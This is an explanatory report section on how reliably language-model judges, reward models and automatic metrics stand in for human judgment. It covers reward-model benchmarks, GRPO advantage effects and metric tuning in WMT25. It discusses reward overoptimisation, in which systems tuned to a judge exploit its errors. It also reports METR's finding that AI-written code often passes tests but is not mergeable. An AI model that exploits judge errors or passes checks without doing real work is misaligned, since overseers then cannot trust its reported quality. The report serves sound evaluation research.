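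Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge that orders every pair of answers correctly is always optimal for this use. Accuracy tests also predict the results of imperfect judges fairly well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark that mostly involves finding the one correct answer among four. Each reward model then chose from 16 answers that a single language model had written to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Scores on the two tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.87, probably partly because the tasks are very similar.

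*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests whether language-model judges can improve another model's answers. In the main task, ten judges each chose from ten answers by the same model. A score of 0 means the judge's choices were as good as the model's default answers, and 1 means the judge always found the best of the ten. Choosing at random scores −0.19, because the default answer tends to be better than the other nine, which were generated with more randomness.

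The best judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, scored 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the best conventional reward model. Four of the ten judges scored below 0. Judges helped most with instruction following and usually made code worse. On two sets of mathematics problems, no judge reliably did better than taking the most common final answer. The judges' written criticism was no more useful, since revising answers in response to it never beat both the default answer and choosing among ten answers. These judges were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so current models would probably do better.

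The scoring method also mattered. Judges that rated each answer from 1 to 5 often gave a 4 or 5 to many of the ten, and the most lenient gave all ten the same high score. Leniency alone would be harmless here, but on a short scale it ties the good answers at the top. The results could then range from very poor to almost perfect, depending on how the ties were broken. Comparing answers in pairs usually worked better, but covering every pair of ten answers takes 45 comparisons.

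Small judges appeared nearly as good as large ones on the original RewardBench. Skywork-Critic 8B was only four points less accurate there than the 70B version, but on JETTS it scored 0.04 and the larger model scored 0.18. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can identify the better one by its style. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had already found in *JudgeBench* that GPT-4o was only slightly better than chance at telling its own correct answers from its incorrect ones.

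### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The judge only has to pick the preferred answer in each pair. A judge that scored four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4 would produce the same pairs as one that scored them 1, 2, 3 and 10.

The method gives a pair worth 3 and 10 the same kind of label as a pair worth 2 and 3, although reversing the first pair does far more damage. Pairwise accuracy counts both errors equally, as it does for translation metrics, so two judges with the same accuracy can do different amounts of harm.

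### Right order, wrong push

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, uses more of the information in the scores. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers and the judge scores them. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Adding 10 to every score in the group or doubling all of them leaves the advantages unchanged, but other changes that preserve the order can alter them. In the example, suppose the judge scores the answers 1, 2, 3 and 4:

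| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Fourth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Advantage from human scores | −0.85 | −0.57 | −0.28 | +1.70 |
| Advantage from judge's scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

The third answer's human score is below the human average of 4, but its judge score is above the judge's average of 2.5. Training on the human scores would therefore make that answer less likely, while training on the judge's scores would make it more likely, even though the judge ranks all four answers in the right order.

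The error may correct itself. As the model learns to write answers like the fourth more often, the judge's average for the group rises, and once it passes 3, the third answer's advantage turns negative. But the model can get stuck before then. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified model that a mediocre answer can delay progress for an arbitrarily long time if the model starts out much more likely to write it than the best answer. In their simulation, the best answer earned a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model first settled on the mediocre answer and stalled. When the team wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 too, the model went straight to the best one.

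Scores that match human scores exactly are therefore not always the best for training. Shang and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. If one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half marks for satisfying either one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, whereas rewarding only answers that satisfied both could teach it both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both kinds of reward tended to work.

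Reward models can easily compress gaps as the judge in the example does, because they usually learn from people's choices between answers rather than from scores. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, which Malik and colleagues also use, the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Suppose people prefer the fourth answer to the third 95% of the time, and the third to the second 90% of the time. The reward gaps are then 2.9 and 2.2, although the human scores differ by 7 points and 1 point. A reward gap measures how consistently people prefer one answer to another, not how much better they think it is.

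### Discarding the gaps, or the scale

If the gaps are unreliable, one option is to train on ranks alone. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives the best answer in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the others evenly between them. The judge's compressed gaps then have no effect. But the third answer in the example gets an advantage of +0.67 whether the scores come from the judge or from humans, so training would wrongly make that answer more likely even if the human scores were perfect.

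On summarisation and chat tasks, models trained on ranks reached GRPO's final reward in fewer steps and, at most stages of training, won more comparisons judged by a language model. Part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is weaker because, with eight answers per prompt, the rank-based advantages have 1.7 times the variance of GRPO's. The models trained on ranks did move away faster.

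The judge in the example reverses no pair of answers, but its scores still push one answer the wrong way. If it swapped its scores for the first and second answers, both would still have negative advantages, as they should. *GRRM* (2026), which applies GRPO to translation, therefore oversimplifies when it argues that GRPO depends on correct ranking within the group and that any reversal misleads training.

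Because GRPO divides out the scale of rewards, it can also remove differences that developers want to keep. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found this in their own method for training judges with GRPO. A judge earned one point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus point if most of its verdicts were also correct when the two answers were swapped. Within any group, the bonus either doubled the reward for every correct verdict or changed nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling, so the bonus had almost no effect on training.

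The same division can magnify trivial gaps. If seven of eight answers score 0 and the other scores 1/40, that answer's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had scored 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a recommender system whose reward is the share of people who named an item. With 40 people, an item named by one person can get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with this reward broke down after about 850 steps, but another, which also controlled the length of the output, went well. Pass/fail rewards largely avoid the problem, because the standard deviation of eight results that include both passes and fails is always between 0.33 and 0.5.

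### Comparing across prompts and checkpoints

Developers also use reward models to filter training data, for example by keeping every answer that scores at least 7. The scores must then mean the same thing for every prompt. Suppose people would give scores of 5, 7 and 9 to three answers to an easy prompt, and the same scores to three answers to a hard prompt. The judge gives 7, 9 and 10 for the easy prompt and 2, 4 and 6 for the hard one. It ranks the answers to each prompt correctly, but the filter keeps all three answers to the easy prompt, including the one people would score 5, and discards all three answers to the hard prompt, including the one people would score 9.

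Training with the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fix the level of one prompt's rewards relative to another's, because adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt changes none of the differences that the reward model learns from. The levels may still be roughly comparable, since the same network scores every prompt, but developers need to check this before they set a cut-off. They also need to check because GPT-4o's scores in *MuRating* were uneven across languages, and a single cut-off could keep more text in some languages than in others even if the text were equally good. Keeping the best third of the answers to each prompt would avoid both problems, but it would also keep poor answers to prompts that have no good ones.

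A training run produces many saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and choosing one means ranking nearly equal systems. Suppose people pass 70% of one checkpoint's answers and 72% of another's. The judge from the four-system example would pass 75% and 76%. By the earlier calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 29,000 judged answers from each checkpoint, or about 8,000 if the labels were error-free.

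Checkpoints have one advantage over unrelated systems because, like the related systems in Kocmi and colleagues' BLEU comparisons, they probably share many of the traits that bias a judge. This is less likely if the model is training on the same judge's scores, since later checkpoints may have learned to exploit the judge's errors.

### Does accuracy predict the trained model's quality?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of preference pairs that it orders correctly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the models trained with the reward model. Later studies have mostly found the same, though their evidence is less conclusive than it first appears.

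Malik and colleagues trained a language model with 17 different reward models, using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Before training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low reward-model scores on RewardBench 2 were a rough sign of poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced language models of about the same quality. Those models performed roughly as well as a DPO-trained model that averaged 60.3 on the nine tests. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training configurations, which may hide differences in how easily training goes wrong.

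Some of the most accurate reward models did much worse. These had usually started from a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a successful reward model rather than using the model itself. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to better results on the Arena-Hard chatbot benchmark.

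One explanation is that accuracy ignores how far apart the rewards are. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow if the reward model gives similar rewards to all the answers the language model is likely to write, even if it orders them perfectly. They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgment. They moved ArmoRM's rewards closer together without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate judge with small gaps between rewards. Training with this judge was slower than with reward models that ordered only 59 to 66% of the language model's own answers correctly.

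Across six reward models, improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the rewards and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy, measured on both the model's own and ready-made answers, had the highest correlation with improvement, 0.94. The negative correlation is weaker evidence against accuracy than it looks, because variance and accuracy on the model's own answers rose together among the five ordinary reward models, and only the artificially squeezed judge breaks that pattern. The main experiment also used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, and this would undo any squeeze that was uniform within each prompt.

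A reward model's accuracy also depends on which answers it is tested on. The reward model that was most accurate on ready-made answers (76%) was the least accurate on answers from the model in training (59%). Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern were poor for training. The best reward model also differed between language models, so no single leaderboard can identify the best one for every language model.

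Some errors also matter less than others. Shang and colleagues devised a version of accuracy that doesn't count a misordered pair as an error if the reward model scores the worse answer below the average for the language model's current answers, since training will usually make that answer less likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with improvement was still below 0.4 and sometimes negative. Like Razin's team, they used a reward model in place of human judges.

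*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of judges with similar accuracy producing different training results. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two judges that explain their verdicts, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. But a model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the same model trained with RRM-32B eventually collapsed. When RRM-32B chose the right answer, it gave an unsound reason 37 to 62% of the time, compared with 20 to 40% for Qwen3-14B. An unsound reason can harm training even when the verdict is right. For example, if a judge prefers the kinder answer because it uses bullet points, the model will learn to use bullet points.

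Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also sound. This stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained models, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy. The collapse explains much of the difference. Among the six other judges in the published results, which didn't lead to a collapse, the correlation was 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Checking the reasons still helps with these judges, but ordinary accuracy is a much better guide than it is across all the judges. The stricter score also relies on Gemini 3 Pro to decide which reasons are sound.

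Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges could produce worse models. They trained models to write stories, using preferences from judges that reasoned before giving a verdict and judges that answered immediately. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes for human-written stories, served as the reference standard. The reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but the immediate judges produced the better model in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also gave better results partway through its training, when it was 79.2% accurate, than later, when it was 82.3% accurate.

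However, the larger judge also answered immediately and came from the same model family, so it may have shared the immediate judges' preferences. Its ratings implied that stories from the immediate judges' side would win about 69% of comparisons in one setting and 82% in the other. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 40 pairs from each setting, those stories won 17 and 25, or 42 of 80. The experiment shows that accuracy on existing stories did not predict the larger judge's ratings of new ones. It doesn't show that immediate judges produce stories people like more, because nobody asked people which stories they preferred.

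Better benchmarks may narrow the gap between how reward models score and how well they work in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores predict results with both best-of-*n* and PPO much better than other benchmarks' scores do.

### Good rankers and good training signals

A judge that ranks systems well can be useless for training. Imagine a judge that gives every answer the true average score of the system that wrote it. It ranks the systems perfectly, but all of one model's answers to a prompt get the same score. GRPO would get no training signal from these scores, and best-of-*n* would be a random choice. Real judges are less extreme, but JuStRank showed that a judge's skill at judging single responses doesn't always match its skill at ranking systems.

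A judge can also rank systems wrongly and still work for training. The judge in an earlier example gave every answer from system X two extra marks and so ranked X above the better system, Y. If a developer trains X with GRPO on its own answers, every answer in the group gets the two extra marks, and they cancel when the program subtracts the group's average, so training goes as well as it would with an unbiased judge. But if the developer builds preference pairs from the answers of both systems, the judge will choose X's answer too often, and the model will learn to imitate the weaker system.

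## Does rank agreement last once systems are tuned to the judge?

When developers train a system on a judge's scores, or let the judge choose which answers users see, they change the systems that the judge later ranks. A rank correlation measured beforehand describes only the systems in the validation study. The judge may rank a system tuned to its scores too high, because selecting answers for high scores favours answers that the judge overrates as well as good ones.

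### What selection does to the judge's errors

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is the answer's quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On single answers, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71, and Kendall's tau is 0.5. Each system's errors average out to zero over many answers, so with enough answers the judge ranks systems perfectly.

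A developer has a model write several answers to each prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. That answer usually scores high partly because it is good and partly because the judge overrates it. In this example, quality and the judge's error vary by the same amount, so on average they contribute equally to the winning score.

| Answers to choose from | Judge's score for the winner | Winner's quality | Judge's error |
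|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose system X's answers have an average quality of 0 and system Y's an average of 1.5, and the judge's average scores match these values, so it correctly ranks Y first. If X's developer then has the judge pick the best of ten answers, X's average quality rises to 1.09 and its average score to 2.18. People would still prefer Y, but the judge now ranks X first. Although the judge hasn't changed, its error now depends on the system, because selection has given X a positive average error and left Y's at zero.

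Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. Picking the best-scoring of many checkpoints does too, although average scores have smaller errors than individual scores.

Agreement also weakens among the answers that the judge scores highly. In this model, the correlation between score and quality is only 0.38 among the top-scoring tenth.

### Two rankings of the same translation systems

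The 2025 WMT contest shows how human raters can judge tuned systems, because its organisers published an automatic ranking before the human one. Kocmi and colleagues warned about systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations, and also noted that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics used in the ranking. The automatic score usually combined five judges. Two were language models prompted to rate translations (GPT-4.1 and Command A), and three were trained metrics (XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi).

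*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, a later paper by Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), reports human results for 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a seven-billion-parameter model, had ranked first in the automatic evaluation for 15 of them. Annotators also scored human translations. Among the machine systems, Shy-hunyuan-MT had the highest average human score in only one of those 15 pairs, English–Korean, and its median place was fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had usually ranked second or third in the automatic evaluation, had the highest average human score of any machine system in 13 of the 16 pairs.

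Some systems moved much further. The ranks below are out of the 18 machine systems that people evaluated in each language pair, and the human scores are out of 100.

| Language pair | System | Automatic place | Human place | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 2nd | 88.2 |
| English–Chinese | Claude 4 | 12th | 3rd | 86.9 |
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 7th | 79.9 |
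| English–Japanese | In2x | 2nd | 12th | 77.8 |
| English–Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10th | 3rd | 84.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1st | 13th | 3.2 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | GPT-4.1 | 10th | 1st | 77.0 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15th | 2nd | 74.0 |

Systems ranked next to each other often aren't statistically distinguishable, but moves of six or more places are too large to dismiss as noise. On English–Japanese, the automatic ranking reversed 38 of the 153 pairs of systems, and 16 of those reversals involved Shy-hunyuan-MT or In2x.

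Kocmi and colleagues suggest that Shy-hunyuan-MT fell because its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on scores from XCOMET-XXL and from GEMBA, a prompted language-model judge. The automatic ranking used a smaller XCOMET and the same kind of prompted judge. The English–Czech scores partly fit this explanation. All three trained metrics rated Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini, with XCOMET scores of 0.639 and 0.574. GPT-4.1 rated Gemini higher, as people did, and Command A scored the two almost equally. The trained metrics therefore seem to have overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT more than the language models did, even though its training had also used a language-model judge.

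The automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic was worse than chance, with a tau of about −0.2, probably for a different reason. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect, and metrics that estimate quality without the target language as an input would tend not to detect this. People also gave very low scores to AyaExpanse-8B, a general model added by the organisers, so this failure didn't require tuning to a metric. The judging instructions for GPT-4.1 did name the target language, and the five systems it scored highest were the same five that people scored highest.

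Reranking by a metric doesn't always lead to a fall, either. In2x used Minimum Bayes Risk (MBR) decoding, which generates several translations and picks the one that a metric scores as most similar to the others on average. Algharb also used MBR decoding, along with quality-estimation metrics, but rose from seventh to second on English–Japanese and from fourth to first on English–Chinese.

For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate all submissions except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic results.

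### When one metric both chooses and grades

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call the use of the same or related metrics for tuning and evaluation "metric interference". They tested it by having different metrics choose among 20 translations from a model called Tower-v2 7B, using MBR decoding. These are the results for English–Chinese, where BLEURT is a trained metric like COMET:

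| How the system chose its translations | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

Each metric's score clearly improved when that metric was used to choose the translations, while the other two metrics' scores worsened. According to the conversion table in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, the COMET gain of 1.16 points would normally correspond to more than 90% agreement with people, but the table assumes that COMET was not used to choose the translations.

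Disagreement between metrics doesn't show which one is right, since chrF could penalise a better translation for using different words from the reference. But Pombal and colleagues found that COMET's scores for a system that used COMET to select its translations were also distorted relative to human ratings from the 2024 contest.

The same problem occurred with language-model judges. When Prometheus 2, an open model built for grading, was used to choose Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but their score on COMET, a separate translation metric, fell from 81.58 to 80.78.

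The effect was milder when a metric chose training data instead of final translations. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of ten million, selected either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection. But most metrics, including ones not used for selection, scored the models trained on filtered data higher than the one trained on the random sample. Filtering therefore probably helped, although the scores don't show which filter was best.

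A common precaution is to evaluate a system with a different metric from the one it was tuned to. This works only if the two metrics make different errors, and trained translation metrics often share training data and architecture. In the 2024 WMT contest, a larger version of Tower that used COMET to select its translations came first in the automatic ranking for all 11 language pairs, but not in the human ranking. XCOMET and MetricX, which hadn't selected the translations, agreed with human judgments no better than COMET did. For pairs of systems that included this one, soft pairwise accuracy was 0.828 for COMET, 0.820 for XCOMET and 0.822 for MetricX.

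Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. They train a statistical model to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that COMET didn't help to choose. The model's prediction for the affected system then replaces that system's real COMET score. The idea is that selection distorts the relationship between COMET and the other metrics, and the prediction restores it.

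MintAdjust reportedly ranks systems more accurately than existing metrics, but the main improvement is tiny. Its accuracy over all pairs was 0.8278, compared with 0.8277 for uncorrected COMET, and its accuracy against the strongest competitors was 0.685, compared with 0.678. Some versions did better, up to 0.866 with only reference-based metrics and more training systems, but choosing the best version after seeing the human results would itself be a form of selection. All the tests also involve a single tuned system. MintAdjust is easy to try because it needs no human labels, but the evidence doesn't justify relying on it to detect that a tuned system has been overrated.

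### When quality starts to fall

With independent normal errors, stronger selection makes the judge's scores overstate quality by more, but quality keeps rising. An answer's expected quality given its score is the score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, which is one half in the example, so a higher score always means higher expected quality.

Rare but large judge errors can make quality fall when answers are selected by the judge's score. Suppose the judge scores ordinary answers exactly right, but one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 5 although its quality is −3. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers gives an average quality of about 1.5, and picking from 100 gives about 2.0. With 1,000 answers, a trick answer usually gets the top score, and the average quality drops to −0.7. A validation sample of 500 answers would contain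 no trick answers 61% of the time, and the judge's rank correlation on it would then be perfect.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters to label pairs of answers, because human labels would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score, which rose at first and then fell.

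They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. With *d* as the square root of this divergence, the change in the gold score followed two curves:

- Best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain wears off. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and bends down more gradually. The reward model's score kept rising after the gold score peaked. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000.

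Larger reward models and more training data both led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A standard safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, only had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

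### Larger judges, more data and ensembles

Later work has found ways to delay the decline, but not to prevent it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and as many as 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit for a simplified setting in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed:

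gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the KL divergence, *M* the number of comparisons, σ the spread of true rewards and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once *K* exceeds the term for the data, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data helps slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only about 40% when *p* is 1. In the experiments, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in gains.

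Raychev and colleagues found that among judges that answered immediately, larger ones trained better story-writing models, even when the judge was already larger than the model in training. For judges that reasoned first, size helped less consistently. But even with a good judge, training could go on too long. One model trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a model trained with the same judge before the judge's specialised training was at 542.

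Combining several reward models can also help. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which robust ensembles reduced the damage. In the simple model at the start of this section, averaging four judges with independent errors would raise the quality of the best of ten answers from 1.09 to 1.38 and cut the average error from 1.09 to 0.34. Averaging would not help if all four judges made the same errors.

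Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh human labels. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimisation but with diminishing gains. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning may explain why. Suppose developers split the total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, and each new reward model is as good on the current answers as the first was on the original ones. If the distances add up, the total gain is *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*). Each doubling of the number of rounds then adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

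In all three experiments, a learned model replaced human judges. The experiments show how a system drifts away from the model that labelled its reward model's training data, but that model makes errors, so human ratings could start to fall at a different point. The WMT results come from people, but they compare finished systems and don't show each system's quality earlier in tuning.

### Gains that people confirm

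Tuning to a judge can still be worthwhile. In both of Gao's curves, quality rises before it falls, so a developer who stops in time keeps the gain. Direct Quality Optimization, a method described in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, tunes a translation model to the preferences of a quality-estimation metric, and human evaluation confirmed that the translations improved. Pombal and colleagues also cite several studies in which people preferred translations that a metric had helped to choose.

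Shy-hunyuan-MT did well for its size. In ten language pairs it was the best of the "constrained" systems, which have published weights and at most 20 billion parameters. On English–Czech, human raters gave it 87.1 and GPT-4.1 80.8. They did not evaluate an untuned version, so we can't tell how much the training on metrics helped or whether it went too far. The automatic ranking exaggerated the model's lead, but the training may still have improved its translations.

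A second judge not used in the tuning can help show when the improvement stops. In the simple model, a judge with independent errors would give X's selected answers an average score of 1.09, which is their true quality. A judge whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's would give them 1.63, which is still too high but well below the first judge's 2.18. A growing gap between the two judges therefore suggests that the first is increasingly overrating the answers.

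A new test set doesn't provide the same protection. *North Small Translate* (2026) tested a Cohere translation model on texts released after the model was finished, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, so the model can't have trained on those texts. But a model that has learned to exploit a judge's errors can do so on new texts too, and only a judge with different errors would reveal the problem.

Human labels are the most direct check, and a few are enough to detect a large exaggeration in the judge's scores. In the simple model, when the judge picks the best of ten answers, it overrates the winners by 1.09 on average. With human marks on 25 winners, the standard error of the estimated overrating would be about 0.26, even if each human mark were as noisy as the judge's. The labels have to be for the tuned system's current answers, because if people marked the original validation answers again,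 the judge would look as good as it did before the tuning.

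## Which deployment decisions need an absolute score?

Someone deploying a system may have to choose between it and a rival, decide whether switching is worthwhile, check that it meets a fixed standard, or decide what to do with each output. These decisions depend on different kinds of agreement between the judge and people. The last column of the table shows how the judge in the four-system example would do on each.

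| Decision | What the judge must get right | The judge in the four-system example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two systems | Their order | Right for every pair |
| Deciding whether a switch is worth its cost | The gap, in units people care about | Reports half of every gap |
| Clearing a fixed standard, or estimating how often something harmful happens | The system's level | Overstates pass rates by 5 to 20 points |
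| Releasing, blocking or rerouting single outputs | Which side of the cut-off each output is on | Passes 40% of bad answers and blocks 10% of good ones |

### A pass mark on the judge's scale

Suppose a company will release any chatbot that gives a good answer at least 60% of the time. All four systems pass by the judge's ratings, but only C and D pass by human ratings. Collecting more answers would not keep the company from releasing B, which scores 65% with the judge. B reaches 60% nearly nine times out of ten with 100 answers, and almost always with 1,000.

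The judge's pass rate is 0.4 + 0.5*p*. The company thinks its 60% mark is a 60% standard, but a system can reach it when people would pass only 40% of its answers. In general, a pass mark *t* on the judge's scale corresponds to a true standard of (*t* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). The judge's scores range from 40%, for a system with no good answers, to 90%, for a flawless one, so with enough answers every system would clear a mark of 35% and none would clear 95%.

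The company could move the pass mark to 70% on the judge's scale, which only C and D reach, but it would need human labels to choose that mark. It could also compare new systems with one already in service that people find acceptable. If that system is C, any system that ranks above it should be acceptable too, so the judge only has to get the order right. This works if the judge treats the systems alike and measures the quality that the standard is about.

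### Code that passes its tests

Automated software tests are also judges, since they pass or fail a program in place of a human reviewer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared tests with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions and found that all of them needed further work before a project could merge them into its code.

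Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so finding none of them mergeable is compatible with a true merge rate of up to about 50%. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. The staff estimated that fixing each one would take an average of 26 minutes, whereas the projects' own developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on a task. These are rough guesses, but a company deciding whether to pay for the agent would need figures like them, because neither the 38% nor the zero measures how much work the agent saves.

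In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects. The changes were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by 0.68, which assumes that maintainers reject good AI work about as often as good human work.

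After this adjustment, the merge rate was still 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The published differences imply that, averaged over five models, about 58% of the solutions passed the tests. Maintainers would have merged about 23% of the solutions before the adjustment and about a third of them after it. They rejected some for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

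Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of those problems.

The upward trend across models held when the judge changed, but its speed is less certain. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and on one of the three projects the merge rate rose faster. METR calls this weak evidence of slower progress.

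If the tests overstate the level, we should also expect the merge rate to rise by fewer points than the test pass rate. METR's figures imply that the test pass rate rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted merge rate by about 18. If maintainers had accepted the same share of test-passing solutions from every model, the merge rate would have risen by about 16. Relative to its level, the merge rate therefore appears to have risen at least as fast as the test pass rate.

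METR also converted both results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
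| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The ratio between the two columns ranges from 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 20 for GPT-5, so no single conversion factor would correct the test-based estimates. The order also changes. GPT-5 ranks second by tests but ties for last by maintainers, who found its code quality much worse than that of Anthropic's models. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because they extrapolate beyond the benchmark's task lengths, and it treats only the large difference in level between the two columns as well established.

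The agents had one attempt and no feedback from reviewers, so the results don't show a limit on what they can do. The newest model tested dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. But for all five models, it would have been wrong to read a 60% score as meaning that the agent could handle 60% of a project's problems unaided.

### Parity with human experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark that compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Experts compared the two without knowing which was which. The experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's. The claim that the best models were approaching parity with experts is based on this result. It is a claim about absolute level because it concerns how close a model is to a fixed point, which here is parity with experts.

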